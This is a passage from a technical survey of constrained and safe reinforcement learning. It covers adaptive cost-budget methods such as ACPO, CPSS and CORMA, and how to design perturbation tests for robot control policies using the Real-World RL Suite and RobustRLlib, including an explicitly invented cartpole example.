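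Their algorithm, ESB-CPO, modifies Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), a 2017 method that keeps each policy update small and checks that the predicted cost after the update is at most d. ESB-CPO adds an extra safety budget to this check. For each step, the extra amount depends on

α(1 − β) / (1 − α) × V_c(s′)

where V_c(s′) is the predicted future cost from the next state. The factor β is 1 while an episode is within budget and falls towards 0 once the episode has overspent, so the term vanishes for episodes that are still within budget. The factor α starts just below 1 and shrinks during training. At α = 0.9 the fraction α/(1 − α) is 9, at 0.5 it is 1, and at 0.1 it is about 0.11.

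The algorithm subtracts the term from the predicted cost if an update makes the policy less likely to enter these costly states, and adds it if the update makes the policy more likely to enter them. Early in training, an update that is only a little safer therefore lowers the predicted cost by a large amount, which leaves plenty of room for changes that increase reward. As α falls, the term shrinks and the check comes close to CPO's original one.

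Xu and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks and present the results mostly as training curves. When a drone had to fly in circles without leaving a safe region, the extra budget was at first much larger than the cost limit. Return and cost both started high, close to those of an unconstrained algorithm, and the cost then fell gradually to the limit. On a Doggo task, they set the limit near the unconstrained algorithm's cost, so a good policy could meet it with little loss of reward. ESB-CPO eventually earned about as much as the unconstrained algorithm, while some of the fixed-budget methods earned much less. This is fairly direct evidence that the constraint can harm the search for a good policy.

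The finished policies were not always within budget, though Xu and colleagues say that their cost met the limit or came very close to it. When they removed the part of the extra budget described above, return dropped significantly and cost was slightly lower.

### Correcting the budget by feedback

A schedule fixed in advance, such as starting at 100 and reaching 25 halfway through training, requires the designer to guess how quickly the policy will learn. Ma and colleagues let the algorithm find the schedule. Their method, ACPO, starts from a large budget and alternates between two problems:

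1. Find the policy with the highest return whose cost is at most the current budget d_k, and record its return as g_k.
2. Find the policy with the lowest cost whose return is at least g_k, and use its cost as the next budget, d_{k+1}.

Suppose the budget starts at 60 and the reward stage reaches a return of 20. The cost stage then looks for a lower-cost policy that still earns 20. It finds one with a cost of 45, so 45 becomes the new budget. If the algorithm solved both problems exactly, a second round would gain nothing, because the best return within the new budget would still be 20. But neural-network training usually stops at an imperfect solution, so another round can find an improvement that the last one missed.

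The alternation may settle at a cost well above or below the one that the designer wanted. ACPO then shifts the budget in proportion to the gap:

Δd = k_p (d_desired − d_old), and d_new = d_old + Δd

With k_p = 0.5 and a desired budget of 25, a policy that has settled at 45 gets a new budget of 35. The algorithm moves to the nearest policy that meets 35 and resumes the alternation. If the policy settles at each new budget, the next two budgets are 30 and 27.5. If the policy has settled far below 25, Δd is positive and the budget loosens.

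Ma and colleagues compared ACPO with fixed-budget methods on four tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym, with a desired budget of 25. The table gives mean return followed by mean cost. IPO is the most informative comparison because ACPO uses IPO to solve both of its stages.

| Task | ACPO | IPO | PPO with a multiplier | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, drive to goals | 26.5 / 26.9 | 25.5 / 27.5 | 20.7 / 21.0 | 19.8 / 27.7 |
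| Car, drive in circles | 14.0 / 24.3 | 13.9 / 26.8 | 13.1 / 151.6 | 13.8 / 35.1 |
| Point, drive to goals | 22.4 / 26.7 | 20.8 / 27.9 | 23.3 / 33.5 | 17.2 / 26.4 |
| Point, drive in circles | 27.1 / 1.1 | 31.5 / 6.2 | 24.8 / 92.0 | 32.7 / 12.9 |

ACPO's return is 4% above IPO's on the first task, less than 1% above on the second and 8% above on the third. Each task had five training runs, and the gap on the first task is well within the variation between runs. On the fourth task, ACPO's return is 14% below IPO's, and it uses only 1.1 of its 25 units of cost. An adaptive budget should prevent this kind of overcautious policy. Ma and colleagues attribute the result to the simplicity of the task, where extra exploration helps little.

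They also treat a cost as better the closer it is to 25, whether above or below. ACPO's 26.9 on the first task therefore beats the 21.0 of PPO with a multiplier, even though PPO with a multiplier is the only method in that row that complies if 25 is treated as a safety limit.

The evidence is better for a simulated four-legged robot with eight costs, each with a budget of 2. Every method met the budgets, and normalised reward was 0.93 for ACPO, 0.85 for IPO and 0.81 for PPO with multipliers. Ma and colleagues also ran IPO with a budget that tightened on a fixed schedule. It reached 0.86, barely more than IPO without a schedule, because its reward dropped as the budget tightened. ACPO avoided most of that drop because its cost stage has to preserve the return already achieved.

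### What a loose start costs

Both methods accept violations during training, and Ma and colleagues state that safety during exploration is outside their aim. Loosening the budget early can add many violations. Suppose a budget falls steadily from 100 to 25 unsafe steps per episode over the first 2,000 episodes, and the policy uses all of it. The average budget over that period is 62.5, or 37.5 above the target, so the schedule permits 75,000 more unsafe steps than a fixed budget of 25 would. A better final policy does not undo real accidents, so early loosening suits training in simulation, provided the designer tests the finished policy against the target budget.

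### What is left in the middle of an episode

An ordinary policy chooses the same way in the same situation whether the robot has already been unsafe on 2 steps or on 24. Sauté RL, from 2022, changes this with its extra input, the unspent share z of the budget. Xu and colleagues use the same quantity to calculate β. It starts at 1 and changes at each step:

z_{t+1} = (z_t − c_t / d) / γ

Without discounting, γ is 1 and z is the fraction of the budget left. If Car has used 15 of its 25 units, z is 0.4. Once z is below zero, the episode has exceeded its budget. With γ = 0.99, z grows even on steps without a cost, because later costs weigh less and the same budget covers more of them. After 100 such steps, z has reached 2.7.

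Sauté RL leaves it to training to teach the policy how to behave as z shrinks. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, instead puts a filter between a finished policy and the vehicle that it drives. The filter, called CPSS, divides the remaining budget by the remaining steps to get a limit for the next action:

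τ_t = g × (B − C_t) / (T − t)

B is the episode budget, C_t is the cost accumulated before step t, and T is the episode length. The published formula also adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The factor g is at most 1 and shrinks when traffic is dense or changing quickly. If the policy proposes an action whose estimated cost is at most τ_t, the filter allows it. Otherwise, the filter substitutes a fallback, the available action with the lowest predicted risk of coming too close to another vehicle.

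With a budget of 25 for 1,000 steps and g = 1, the limit starts at 25/1,000 = 0.025 per step. If the vehicle has used 15 after 400 steps, it has 10 left for the remaining 600, and the limit falls to about 0.017. If it had used nothing, the limit would have risen to about 0.042. If dense traffic reduced g to 0.5, the limit of 0.017 would fall to about 0.008.

If every action stays within its limit, the total cost of every episode, not only the average, stays within B. The next action can use at most 1/600 of the remaining budget with 600 steps to go, and at most all of it with one step to go, so the remainder never becomes negative. Tomashevskiy explicitly assumes that the cost estimate is accurate and that some fallback within the limit exists. A car boxed in by other traffic may have no such fallback.

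The rule also requires a cost that varies in small increments. If each step costs either 0 or 1, limits of 0.025 and 0.017 both forbid every unsafe step. With 10 units of budget left, the limit would reach 1 only when 10 steps remained, and the filter would then permit an unsafe action on each of them. CPSS avoids this because its cost rises gradually as the vehicle gets closer to others.

Tomashevskiy tested the filter on four simulated driving tasks, with traffic that ranged from stable to highly changeable. With the same driving policy, the average collision rate fell from 0.0822 without the filter to 0.0069 with it, a reduction of 91.6%. The smallest reduction was 83.8%, at an intersection. This comparison shows that filtering helps, but not how much of the benefit comes from tracking a budget, because a filter with one constant limit might have prevented most of the same collisions.

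Another weakness is that τ_t applies only to the cost of the next step. Turning into a narrow corridor may add no immediate cost but make ten unsafe steps unavoidable. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by comparing the remaining budget with a prediction of all future cost. Its filter, Q-Barrier, leaves an action's weight unchanged if the prediction fits within the budget and otherwise multiplies the weight by e^(−excess). With 10 units left, an action with a predicted future cost of 9 keeps its full weight, and one with a predicted cost of 12 keeps e⁻², or about 14%, of its weight. The filter uses the highest prediction from several networks to reduce the risk of underestimating the cost. It can still let an over-budget action through, and Kwon and colleagues say their analysis does not certify the safety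 of the whole system.

### One policy for many budgets

There is no obvious way to make a policy trained for a budget of 25 follow a budget of 10. In CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues trained PPOLag separately for each budget they tried. The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT), from 2023, takes the budget as an input instead. It learns from a fixed set of recorded episodes by imitating the action taken at each step, given the state and the total reward and cost still to come in that episode. At the start of a new episode, the user enters a target return and a budget in place of those totals. After each step, the system subtracts the reward and cost just received and feeds in the remainders.

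This procedure does not force the cost to stay within the number entered, because the network has only learned which actions tended to accompany low remaining costs in the data. The two inputs can also conflict. If the user asks for a return of 80 at a budget under which no recorded episode earned more than 50, the network has to miss at least one target, and a high target return can lead it to exceed the budget.

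Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, remove the actions that would overspend before the policy chooses among the rest. They first estimate Q*_c(s, a), the lowest expected future cost that any policy could achieve after taking action a in state s. With a budget of δ remaining, the policy may use only the actions for which

Q*_c(s, a) ≤ δ

For example, a ship reaches a fork where the left channel leads to a future safety cost of at least 4 and the right channel to at least 12. The ship can take only the left channel if it has 10 left in its budget, either channel if it has 15, and neither if it has 3. These minimums do not depend on the budget or the reward, so one estimate of them works for every budget, and training does not need a Lagrange multiplier.

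After each step the budget becomes (δ − c)/γ, which is Sauté RL's update multiplied by d. This works when actions have predictable results but, as Brahmanage and Kumar point out, fails when they don't. Suppose δ is 1 and an action leads with equal probability to a state with no further cost or to one where the lowest possible future cost is 2. The expected cost is 1, so the action is allowed. If the agent lands in the second state, it still has a budget of 1 but every available action needs 2, so the rule allows none of them, even though the policy meets its budget on average. For random environments, Brahmanage and Kumar therefore track a different quantity instead of the exact remaining budget. They report that their method matches or outperforms earlier ones while staying safe, both on standard benchmarks and on a navigation task built from historical ship movements. Its safety still depends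 on how well the recorded data support the estimate of Q*_c.

### Requested and actual cost in unfamiliar tasks

How closely cost follows the requested budget is harder to determine when the policy must also work out what the task is. In-context reinforcement learning trains a network on many tasks and then freezes it. In a new task, the network takes the history of its earlier episodes as input, and its behaviour changes as that history grows. In two 2026 papers, one group tested such policies in five environments: a dark grid world with hidden obstacles, two navigation tasks in which the robot cannot see goals or hazards until it reaches them, and two running tasks with a hidden speed limit.

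Q-Barrier is the earlier of the two methods. Kwon and colleagues added it to SCARED, a policy that already took the remaining budget as an input, and tested the combination at a range of budgets. Average cost stayed within the budget at most levels. Violations occurred only at budgets near zero, where a small error in the predicted cost is enough to exceed the budget.

However, the cost did not rise to match larger budgets. In the grid world, the requested budgets ranged from 1 to 15 and averaged about 8, but the mean cost was 0.87, compared with 1.66 for SCARED alone. Leaving budget unused does no harm where the robot can do the whole task safely, and Q-Barrier's return in the grid world was 46% higher than SCARED's. In HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, Q-Barrier cut average cost by 81% and return by 39%. The filter was probably too pessimistic there, and its predictions of what would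 happen next were also less accurate than in the other four environments.

*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, also counts how many episodes went over budget. Its networks imitate a scripted teacher that explores more when more budget remains. One set of training histories always started at the maximum budget, and another started at budgets drawn at random from the whole range. In the grid world, the network trained on varied budgets went over budget 8.5 percentage points less often and earned a higher return. In the two navigation tasks, training on varied budgets nearly doubled the return, but the cost rose in both. The comparison somewhat favours varied budgets, because the fixed histories all used the loosest budget while the tests used the full range. Histories fixed at a middle budget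 would have made a fairer comparison.

The paper's second proposal, A-Lag, keeps using a Lagrange multiplier, λ, after training. It makes actions with a high predicted cost less likely. After each episode, it adjusts λ much as a Lagrangian method does during training, except that it first divides the gap between cost and budget by the largest budget. The table compares A-Lag with Safe AD, the same network without the multiplier.

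| Environment | Requested budgets | Mean cost, Safe AD | Mean cost, A-Lag | Episodes over budget, Safe AD | Episodes over budget, A-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world | 1–15 | 3.85 | 3.45 | 22.9% | 18.0% |
| Point navigation | 10–50 | 10.04 | 9.69 | 13.9% | 13.7% |
| Car navigation | 10–50 | 14.77 | 11.80 | 20.7% | 16.4% |
| HalfCheetah | 0–15 | 3.70 | 3.59 | 12.3% | 15.8% |
| Ant | 0–15 | 5.55 | 4.08 | 35.6% | 18.4% |

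The mean cost is about half the average requested budget or less in every row except Ant under Safe AD, yet between one in eight and one in three episodes exceeded their own budgets. An average over many different budgets can hide these violations, because low-cost episodes with large budgets offset high-cost episodes with small ones.

A-Lag's advantage over Safe AD is also less certain than it appears in the table. Its final return was lower in four of the five environments, by 18% in Ant. In Ant, A-Lag's mean cost was already lower than Safe AD's, at 3.54, with the multiplier λ held at zero. Both methods learn to choose actions in the same way, so chance differences between training runs may explain much of that gap. Using the multiplier raised A-Lag's mean cost in Ant to 4.08, although it made the agent exceed its budget less often. When Kwon and colleagues varied the share of expert examples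 in the training data, A-Lag had the lower mean cost in 16 of 25 combinations.

They also tested a version of CDT, which did not follow its budgets at all in the running tasks. In Ant, its mean cost was 43.2, although the requested budgets never exceeded 15. This version received the target return and budget only at the beginning of its input, whereas the original receives them at every step, and it used training settings chosen for the other networks. The result is therefore weak evidence against CDT itself.

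### Unseen combinations of budgets

With several costs, a user can ask for a combination of budgets that never occurred in training even if each number is familiar. Ni, You and colleagues (2026), in *CORMA*, test this directly. They measure how far a requested combination κ is from the nearest combination κ′ in the training region, with N budgets:

distance = min over κ′ of √( (1/N) × Σ ((κ_i − κ′_i) / κ′_i)² )

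A driving agent might have three budgets, for collisions, driving too fast and driving too slowly. If the nearest combination seen in training is (20, 10, 40) and the user asks for (10, 10, 40), one budget differs by half and the distance is √(0.25/3), or about 0.29. Halving all three budgets gives a distance of 0.5. Ni and colleagues sort requests by distance into four bands, called seen (a distance of zero), slight, moderate and severe.

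The method, also called CORMA, sets a target return to suit the budgets. One small network per constraint predicts what return is achievable under that constraint's budget and how uncertain that prediction is. Another network weights the predictions, and the system combines them so that less uncertain ones count for more. If one network predicts 60 with a standard deviation of 10, another predicts 80 with a standard deviation of 20, and the weighting network gives them equal weights, the target is 64. A larger network then chooses actions using this target and the remaining budgets.

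Ni and colleagues first tested CORMA on ten tasks without separating requests by distance. They divided each cost by its budget and reported the largest ratio, so a value of 1 or less means every budget was met. CORMA's averages were between 0.89 and 0.98 on all ten tasks, so on average its cost came close to the tightest budget without exceeding it. A version of CDT adapted to several constraints met its budgets on one of the ten tasks, and its ratios reached 1.91. When Ni and colleagues replaced CORMA's separate networks with a single one for all constraints, the ratio was above 1 on every task.

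The reported results for unseen budget combinations come from a task in which a drone flies in circles under all three constraints. Without further training, CORMA kept each of the three costs within its budget in the slight, moderate and severe bands, while the other methods' violations grew with distance from the training combinations. This is the best result here for a policy that has to follow unfamiliar budgets, but it covers one task.

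The distance formula also doesn't distinguish tightened budgets from loosened ones. Cutting every budget by half and raising every budget by half both give a distance of 0.5, although a policy already within budget meets the raised budgets without changing. The other methods broke their budgets more often at greater distances, so the more distant requests probably included many tightened budgets. Counting successes separately for tightened and loosened budgets would show how much of CORMA's success came from the tightened ones, which are harder to meet.

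## How a perturbation test is built

A perturbation test keeps the policy and its budget fixed and changes the environment, whereas the tests described so far mostly varied the budget. For example, it can show whether a robot that averaged at most 25 unsafe steps per episode in training still does so with a heavier load or a slower motor.

### New layouts, new physics and new tasks

Researchers use "generalisation" to mean three things. The mildest is coping with new layouts. Safety Gym rearranges the room before every episode, in both training and testing, so a policy that does well there has not just memorised a route. But the test rooms come from the same random procedure as the training rooms, and the expected cost J_c(π) already averages over that procedure. A test in new rooms therefore estimates the same expected cost that training constrained, using a new sample of rooms.

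Changing the physics or sensors changes J_c, so a constraint that applied only to the nominal environment does not limit the cost in the changed one.

A changed task has a different reward, cost or goal. The hidden speed limits that Kwon and colleagues used are an example. If the limit drops, a robot that runs exactly as it did in training can exceed its budget.

The same change can count as a different kind of test depending on how the policy was trained. In *RobustRLlib*, a library of algorithms and perturbation tests, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) move a robot arm's target by 25 cm and classify this as a change of task. In Safety Gym, the goal appears somewhere new in every episode, so the same displacement would be just another layout.

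### Types of perturbation

Most perturbation tests change the physics, the sensors or the motors. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Real-World RL Suite to simulate such problems. The examples below come from that suite and from RobustRLlib.

| Perturbation | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
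| Mass, length or friction | A physical property of the robot or its surroundings | A cabinet weighs 40% more than usual (RobustRLlib) |
| Action noise | A random error in every command | Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, 0.3 or 1.0 (suite) |
| Delay | Commands take effect late, or readings arrive late | 3, 6 or 9 steps (suite) |
| Observation noise | Readings contain errors, freeze or drop to zero | Each reading has a 5% chance of freezing for 5 steps (suite) |
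| Worst-case disturbance | An algorithm picks the disturbance to harm the policy, within a limit | Each reading shifts by at most 0.05, in whatever direction changes the action most (RobustRLlib) |
| Disturbance correlated over time | The disturbance depends on its earlier values | A joint stiffens from episode to episode, then returns to normal, like a worn part that someone replaces (suite) |

Correlation between errors matters because independent errors partly cancel, so they add up more slowly than a lasting error. Suppose every command to a wheel contains an error of typical size 0.1. After 100 steps, independent errors typically add up to about 1, because their sum grows with the square root of the number of steps. If the error is 0.1 in the same direction every time, the sum is 10. A robot that stays clear of a danger zone despite random motor noise may therefore drift into it when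 one motor is slightly miscalibrated.

A worst-case disturbance depends on the policy, so two policies under the same limit face different disturbances. The attack on readings in RobustRLlib looks for the largest change in the action, not the largest increase in cost, so it may miss a smaller change in the action that would steer the robot into a hazard. A policy that stays safe under this attack may therefore still be unsafe in the worst case.

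Delays measured in steps are hard to compare across robots because the length of a step varies. In RobustRLlib, four steps last 80 milliseconds for the humanoid, 67 for the drawer-opening arm and 32 for the one-legged hopper.

*Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees* (Queeney, Ozcan and colleagues, 2023) points out that most robust training methods assume a particular form of disturbance, such as a push or a change in friction, and may not protect against others. Tests have the same limitation, so good results over a range of pole lengths don't show whether a policy can handle delayed commands.

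### The Real-World RL Suite

The suite adds constraints and perturbations to eight tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, an older collection of simulated bodies.

| Body | Tasks | Constraints | Physical properties that can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | Swing up, balance | Cart position, cart acceleration, pole velocity near upright | Pole length, pole mass, joint damping, slider damping |
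| Walker (two legs) | Walk, run | Joint angles, joint velocities, dangerous falls, upright torso | Thigh length, torso length, joint damping, friction |
| Quadruped | Walk, run | Joint angles, joint velocities, upright body, force on the feet | Shin length, torso density, joint damping, friction |
| Humanoid | Stand, walk | Joint angles, joint velocities, upright body, force on the head, torso and feet | Joint damping, friction, head size |

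Cartpole is the simplest environment. A pole is hinged to a cart that slides along a track. In the swing-up task, the pole starts by hanging down, and the cart has to swing it upright and keep it there. The position constraint, x_l < x < x_r, keeps the cart on the middle stretch of the track. The pole-velocity constraint limits the pole's angular velocity only when the pole is within a set angle of upright, so the policy may swing the pole fast near the bottom but has to slow it down before it reaches the top.

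At each step, the suite reports whether each constraint holds. It does not combine the constraints into one cost or set a budget, so the tester has to do both. If the cart breaks all three constraints in one step, the cost could be 1 (counting the step) or 3 (counting each violation), and a budget of 100 is up to three times stricter under the second rule. By default, the policy also observes which constraints are satisfied. A real robot might not have the sensors to detect this, in which case the tester should switch that input off.

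The safety coefficient scales the limits, which have their base values at 1. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues warn that a coefficient of 0 probably makes the task unsolvable. A perturbation test should use the same coefficient as training. With a lower one, the limits would be stricter and the environment would also be different, so the tester could not tell which change had raised the cost.

For each physical property, the tester chooses a range and a schedule. The property can stay at one value, jump to a random value in the range, wander, drift in one direction, or rise gradually and reset. These changes happen between episodes, at an interval the tester sets. RobustRLlib also has changes within an episode, such as motor strength falling from 100% to 80% over 1,000 steps.

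Dulac-Arnold and colleagues trained policies in the nominal environment and then varied each property in turn. In many cases, this made the policy fail completely. They measured return and did not train the policies to meet any constraint, so the results do not show whether a constrained policy would have stayed within a budget.

### A complete test on cartpole

A test of a constrained policy on the swing-up task could have five steps.

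1. Define the cost and the budget. A step costs 1 if the cart leaves its stretch of track or the pole turns too fast near upright, and 0 otherwise. The budget is 100 per 1,000-step episode, the number that Queeney and Benosman used for tasks from the suite.
2. Train five policies with a pole length of 1.0, the nominal value, each from a different random seed. Then freeze them, so that neither the network nor the multiplier changes again.
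3. Fix the test lengths before looking at any results: 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.7, 2.3 and 3.0. These are the nominal length and the endpoints of the suite's four published ranges for the pole.
4. Run each policy for 20 episodes at each length, with the same random starting positions throughout. This takes 9 × 5 × 20 = 900 episodes.
5. At each length, record the mean cost, its overshoot (the amount above the budget) and the mean return.

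The results might look like this. The numbers are invented.

| Pole length | Mean cost | Overshoot | Mean return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 310 | 210 | 240 |
| 0.5 | 180 | 80 | 520 |
| 0.7 | 120 | 20 | 700 |
| 0.9 | 97 | 0 | 790 |
| 1.0 (nominal) | 92 | 0 | 800 |
| 1.1 | 95 | 0 | 795 |
| 1.7 | 130 | 30 | 640 |
| 2.3 | 90 | 0 | 310 |
| 3.0 | 40 | 0 | 60 |

Short poles are harder to control because they fall faster. For a uniform pole of length L on a fixed hinge, a small lean grows in proportion to e^(t√(3g/2L)), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The lean doubles in 0.18 seconds at the nominal length, but in 0.10 seconds at 0.3 metres. A policy timed for the nominal pole will tend to correct a short one too late.

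The longest pole has the lowest cost in the table because the policy fails at the task. Lifting a pole three times as long takes three times as much energy if its mass stays the same, so a policy trained at the nominal length may never get it upright. The pole-velocity constraint applies only near upright, so a policy that never raises the pole cannot violate it. The test has to record return as well as cost, because a length of 3.0 would look safest on cost alone.

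### Choosing the test values

A test range doesn't have to be centered on the nominal value, and in the suite it often isn't. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues designed their four ranges per robot for varying the physics during training, but a tester can reuse them. The quadruped's ranges all start at its nominal shin length of 0.25, and the widest extends to 2.0, so a test on them wouldn't cover shorter legs. The humanoid's nominal joint damping is 0.1, but its supposedly easiest range is 0.6–0.8, and only the hardest range includes the nominal value.

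How the tester samples a range also affects the balance between values above and below the nominal one. If the tester draws pole lengths uniformly from 0.3–3.0, 74% of them are longer than the nominal pole. If the logarithm of the length is uniform instead, 48% are longer, and halving and doubling are equally likely wherever both fit within the range. RobustRLlib uses log-uniform sampling for some physical properties.

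Widening the range can change the conclusion. In the invented results, the policy is within budget at all three lengths from 0.9 to 1.1 but over it at four of the nine lengths overall. Neither count means much without a reason to expect those lengths. Measurements from real hardware are a good basis for choosing the range. For a two-armed robot that inserts a battery into a mouse, Chen and colleagues took the command delay (83 milliseconds) and command noise (0.020 radians) from the real machine's logs. They set both as the second of four test levels, so the test covers conditions milder and harsher than the real ones.

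The meaning of a test result also depends on whether the test values lie inside the training range. Suppose training draws pole lengths at random from 0.7 to 1.7. A test at 0.9 then checks how well the policy learned the conditions it was trained on, while a test at 2.3 is a true hold-out perturbation. For a policy trained only at 1.0, both values are new. Queeney and Benosman's method also falls in this single-value category, since it collects data from one environment. Comparisons between methods are hard to interpret unless the paper states the training values for each.

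More test episodes, or rollouts, make the measured cost of a policy more precise, but they do nothing about differences between training runs. If the true mean costs of separately trained policies vary with standard deviation σ_s, and the costs of a policy's episodes vary around its own mean with standard deviation σ_e, then the average over S policies with N episodes each has a standard error of

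√(σ_s²/S + σ_e²/(S × N))

RobustRLlib uses five policies and 20 episodes per policy for each condition in its main tests, and three policies and 128 episodes per policy for its humanoid and drawer-opening arm. If the standard deviation is 20 between policies (σ_s) and 75 between episodes of the same policy (σ_e), the standard errors are 11.7 and 12.2. The second design is slightly less precise, despite having nearly four times as many episodes, because it has fewer policies.

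### The ranges in RobustRLlib

RobustRLlib covers 17 robust algorithms and 273 perturbed settings, most of which change one property at a time. The table compares some of its ranges with the suite's, as multiples of the nominal value.

| Benchmark and body | Property | Mildest | Most severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suite, cartpole | Pole length | 0.9–1.1 | 0.3–3.0 |
| Suite, walker | Thigh length | 1–1.1 | 0.4–3.1 |
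| Suite, quadruped | Shin length | 1–1.2 | 1–8 |
| RobustRLlib, three running and hopping robots | Gravity | 0.9 and 1.1 | 0.6 and 1.4 |
| RobustRLlib, racing car | Surface friction | 0.9 and 1.1 | 0.6 and 0.7 |
| RobustRLlib, ball in an open maze | Motor strength | 0.4 | 0.05 |

RobustRLlib's ranges for the running and hopping robots are modest and centred on the nominal value. One of its methods, DR-SAC, trains these robots with gravity, body proportions and motor strength drawn from 0.9–1.1 times nominal. The mildest test is therefore at the edge of DR-SAC's training range, and the other three levels are outside it. The combined tests are far more extreme. For a robot arm that pushes an object, they vary joint damping between 0.02 and 1,800 times the nominal value and also change mass, motor strength, sensing and timing.

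RobustRLlib measures a safety cost on only one task, in which a robot arm opens a drawer. The arm incurs a cost when its joints violate their limits, and the budget is 20 per episode. Fourteen tests each push one property beyond its training range. For example, robot friction ranges from 0.8 to 1.25 in training, and the test values are 0.4 and 1.8. Chen and colleagues report the share of episodes within budget, which, like a chance constraint, ignores how large each violation is. For the humanoid, "safety" means staying up for 20 seconds despite delayed commands, with no cost budget. The other results measure task performance, which can hide violations. For example, one policy opened the drawer in nearly every episode but never stayed within budget.

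The drawer comparison also mixes differences between algorithms with differences in training. Two of its five methods were designed to satisfy a safety constraint when the physics changes. One of them, SPiDR-PPO, trained with varied physics, including cabinets of 0.8 to 1.2 times the usual mass. The other, RAMU-PPO, is an adaptation of Queeney and Benosman's method and trained only in the nominal environment. A cabinet of 1.4 times the usual mass is outside the training conditions of both, but further outside RAMU-PPO's. If SPiDR-PPO stays within budget more often, the varied training may be the reason. The comparison can still help someone choose between the two methods as they stand, but it can't show which algorithm would perform better with the same training.

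### When the budget may be out of reach

A violation in a perturbed environment shows a flaw in the policy only if a better policy could have avoided it. The same is true of a drop in return. With 5% of its motor strength, the ball in the maze accelerates at a twentieth of the usual rate. Even without friction, it takes about 4.5 times as long to cover the same distance from rest, so any policy will probably reach fewer goals in the same number of steps.

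The same can happen with a cost budget. Suppose a cartpole simulator runs 100 steps per second, commands arrive nine steps late, and the pole length is 0.3. A small lean then nearly doubles before any correction takes effect. If the limit on the pole's velocity is tight enough, no policy can both keep the pole up and stay within the cost budget. A policy that never moves the cart might meet the budget, so the tester has to check whether some policy has both J_c ≤ d and a return of at least g, the lowest return that counts as doing the job.

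The usual way to find out is to train a reference policy in the perturbed environment, with the same algorithm and budget, and compare the two policies. The next table adds invented reference results to some of the invented results above. Each cell gives cost, then return.

| Pole length | Policy trained at 1.0 | Reference policy trained at this length | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 310 / 240 | 190 / 410 | The budget may be infeasible |
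| 0.5 | 180 / 520 | 98 / 700 | A better policy could have met the budget |
| 1.7 | 130 / 640 | 96 / 760 | A better policy could have met the budget |
| 3.0 | 40 / 60 | 99 / 420 | The tested policy is within budget but useless, and a better one exists |

At 0.3, the tested policy is 210 over budget and the reference policy is 90 over, so at least 120 of the tested policy's excess was avoidable. The remaining 90 may not have been.

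A reference policy gives firm evidence only when it succeeds. If it still fails across several seeds and a longer run, infeasibility is a more likely explanation, but the failures don't prove it.

There is also an objection to the comparison even when the reference succeeds. The reference policy is a specialist that trained on one pole length, whereas the tested policy has to manage without knowing which pole it has. Queeney and colleagues work with a stricter problem that captures this. One policy has to stay within budget in every environment of the uncertainty set, and among such policies the best is the one with the highest worst-case return:

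maximise over π: min over p of J_r(π, p)

subject to J_c(π, p) ≤ d for every environment p

It can be impossible for a single policy to meet the budget in every environment, even when each environment has a policy that meets it. For example, a vehicle's steering might be wired normally or backwards. Turning the wheel the right way has a cost of 0, and turning it the wrong way has a cost of 100. A policy specialized for either wiring has a cost of 0 on that wiring. A policy that cannot tell which wiring it has does best across both by choosing at random. Its expected cost is then 50 on each, so it cannot meet a budget of 25 on both. A policy that remembered how the vehicle had just responded might do better. A second reference policy, trained across the whole range of environments, would show what one policy can achieve.

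Neither the Real-World RL Suite nor RobustRLlib trains a reference policy to meet a cost budget in the perturbed environment. RobustRLlib scales its main scores with fixed values for each task, regardless of how much the environment changes. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues came closer by also training agents with all the perturbations switched on. On cartpole, the average return of one standard algorithm, D4PG, fell from 860 without perturbations to 482, 175 and 108 at the three levels of difficulty. A policy from the nominal environment whose average return was 170 at the middle level would therefore have done about as well as one trained there. However, these agents had no cost constraint. The perturbations also included delayed rewards, which make learning harder, so a better training method might have achieved higher returns in the same environments.

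Reference policies multiply the amount of training. The cartpole test needs five runs without them and 45 with them, counting the nominal policies, which already serve as the reference at 1.0. But policies for simulated robots of this kind train quickly. Chen and colleagues report that training PPO on a two-legged walker takes about 0.8 hours on one H100, a data-centre graphics processor. Their main tests include 24 perturbed settings for that robot, so training five reference policies for each would take about 96 hours on one processor. A constrained version of PPO would need somewhat longer, but for robots this simple, computing time is not a strong reason to leave out the reference policies.

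## Constraint violations under perturbation, and training against them

In 2020, Mankowitz and colleagues tested whether a constrained policy keeps to its budget after the physics changes, a question they knew of no earlier study addressing. They trained a constrained version of D4PG on ten tasks from the Real-World RL Suite until the policy solved each task and met its constraint on average. They then froze the policies and varied a physical property in each task. As the property moved away from its nominal value, return fell and overshoot rose. The pattern was the same for the cartpole, the walker and the quadruped.

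Training had worked as intended. A Lagrangian method lowers λ whenever the nominal cost is under budget, so it tends to remove any safety margin that reduces reward. The trained policy's cost is therefore often close to the limit, and a slightly heavier pole can be enough to raise it above the limit.

### Preparing for the worst case

Mankowitz and colleagues set out to solve the robust problem that Queeney and colleagues later adopted, which asks for the highest worst-case return among policies that stay within budget throughout an uncertainty set. They write the constraint as a limit on the highest cost in the set:

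max over p of J_c(π, p) ≤ β

Here β is the cost budget and p ranges over the environments in the set. The environment with the lowest return may not have the highest cost. For example, in the invented cartpole results, the longest pole gave the lowest return and the shortest pole gave the highest cost. A variant of the objective uses the worst case only for cost and keeps the nominal return. It is meant for tasks where a change in physics is likely to affect safety much more than performance.

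To solve the problem, the algorithm learns two predictions for each state: the future return V_r(s) and the future cost V_c(s). An ordinary algorithm updates both from the next state that it observed. The robust version updates each from whichever environment gives the worst prediction:

V_r(s) = r(s, a) + γ × min over p of E_p[V_r(s′)]

V_c(s) = c(s, a) + γ × max over p of E_p[V_c(s′)]

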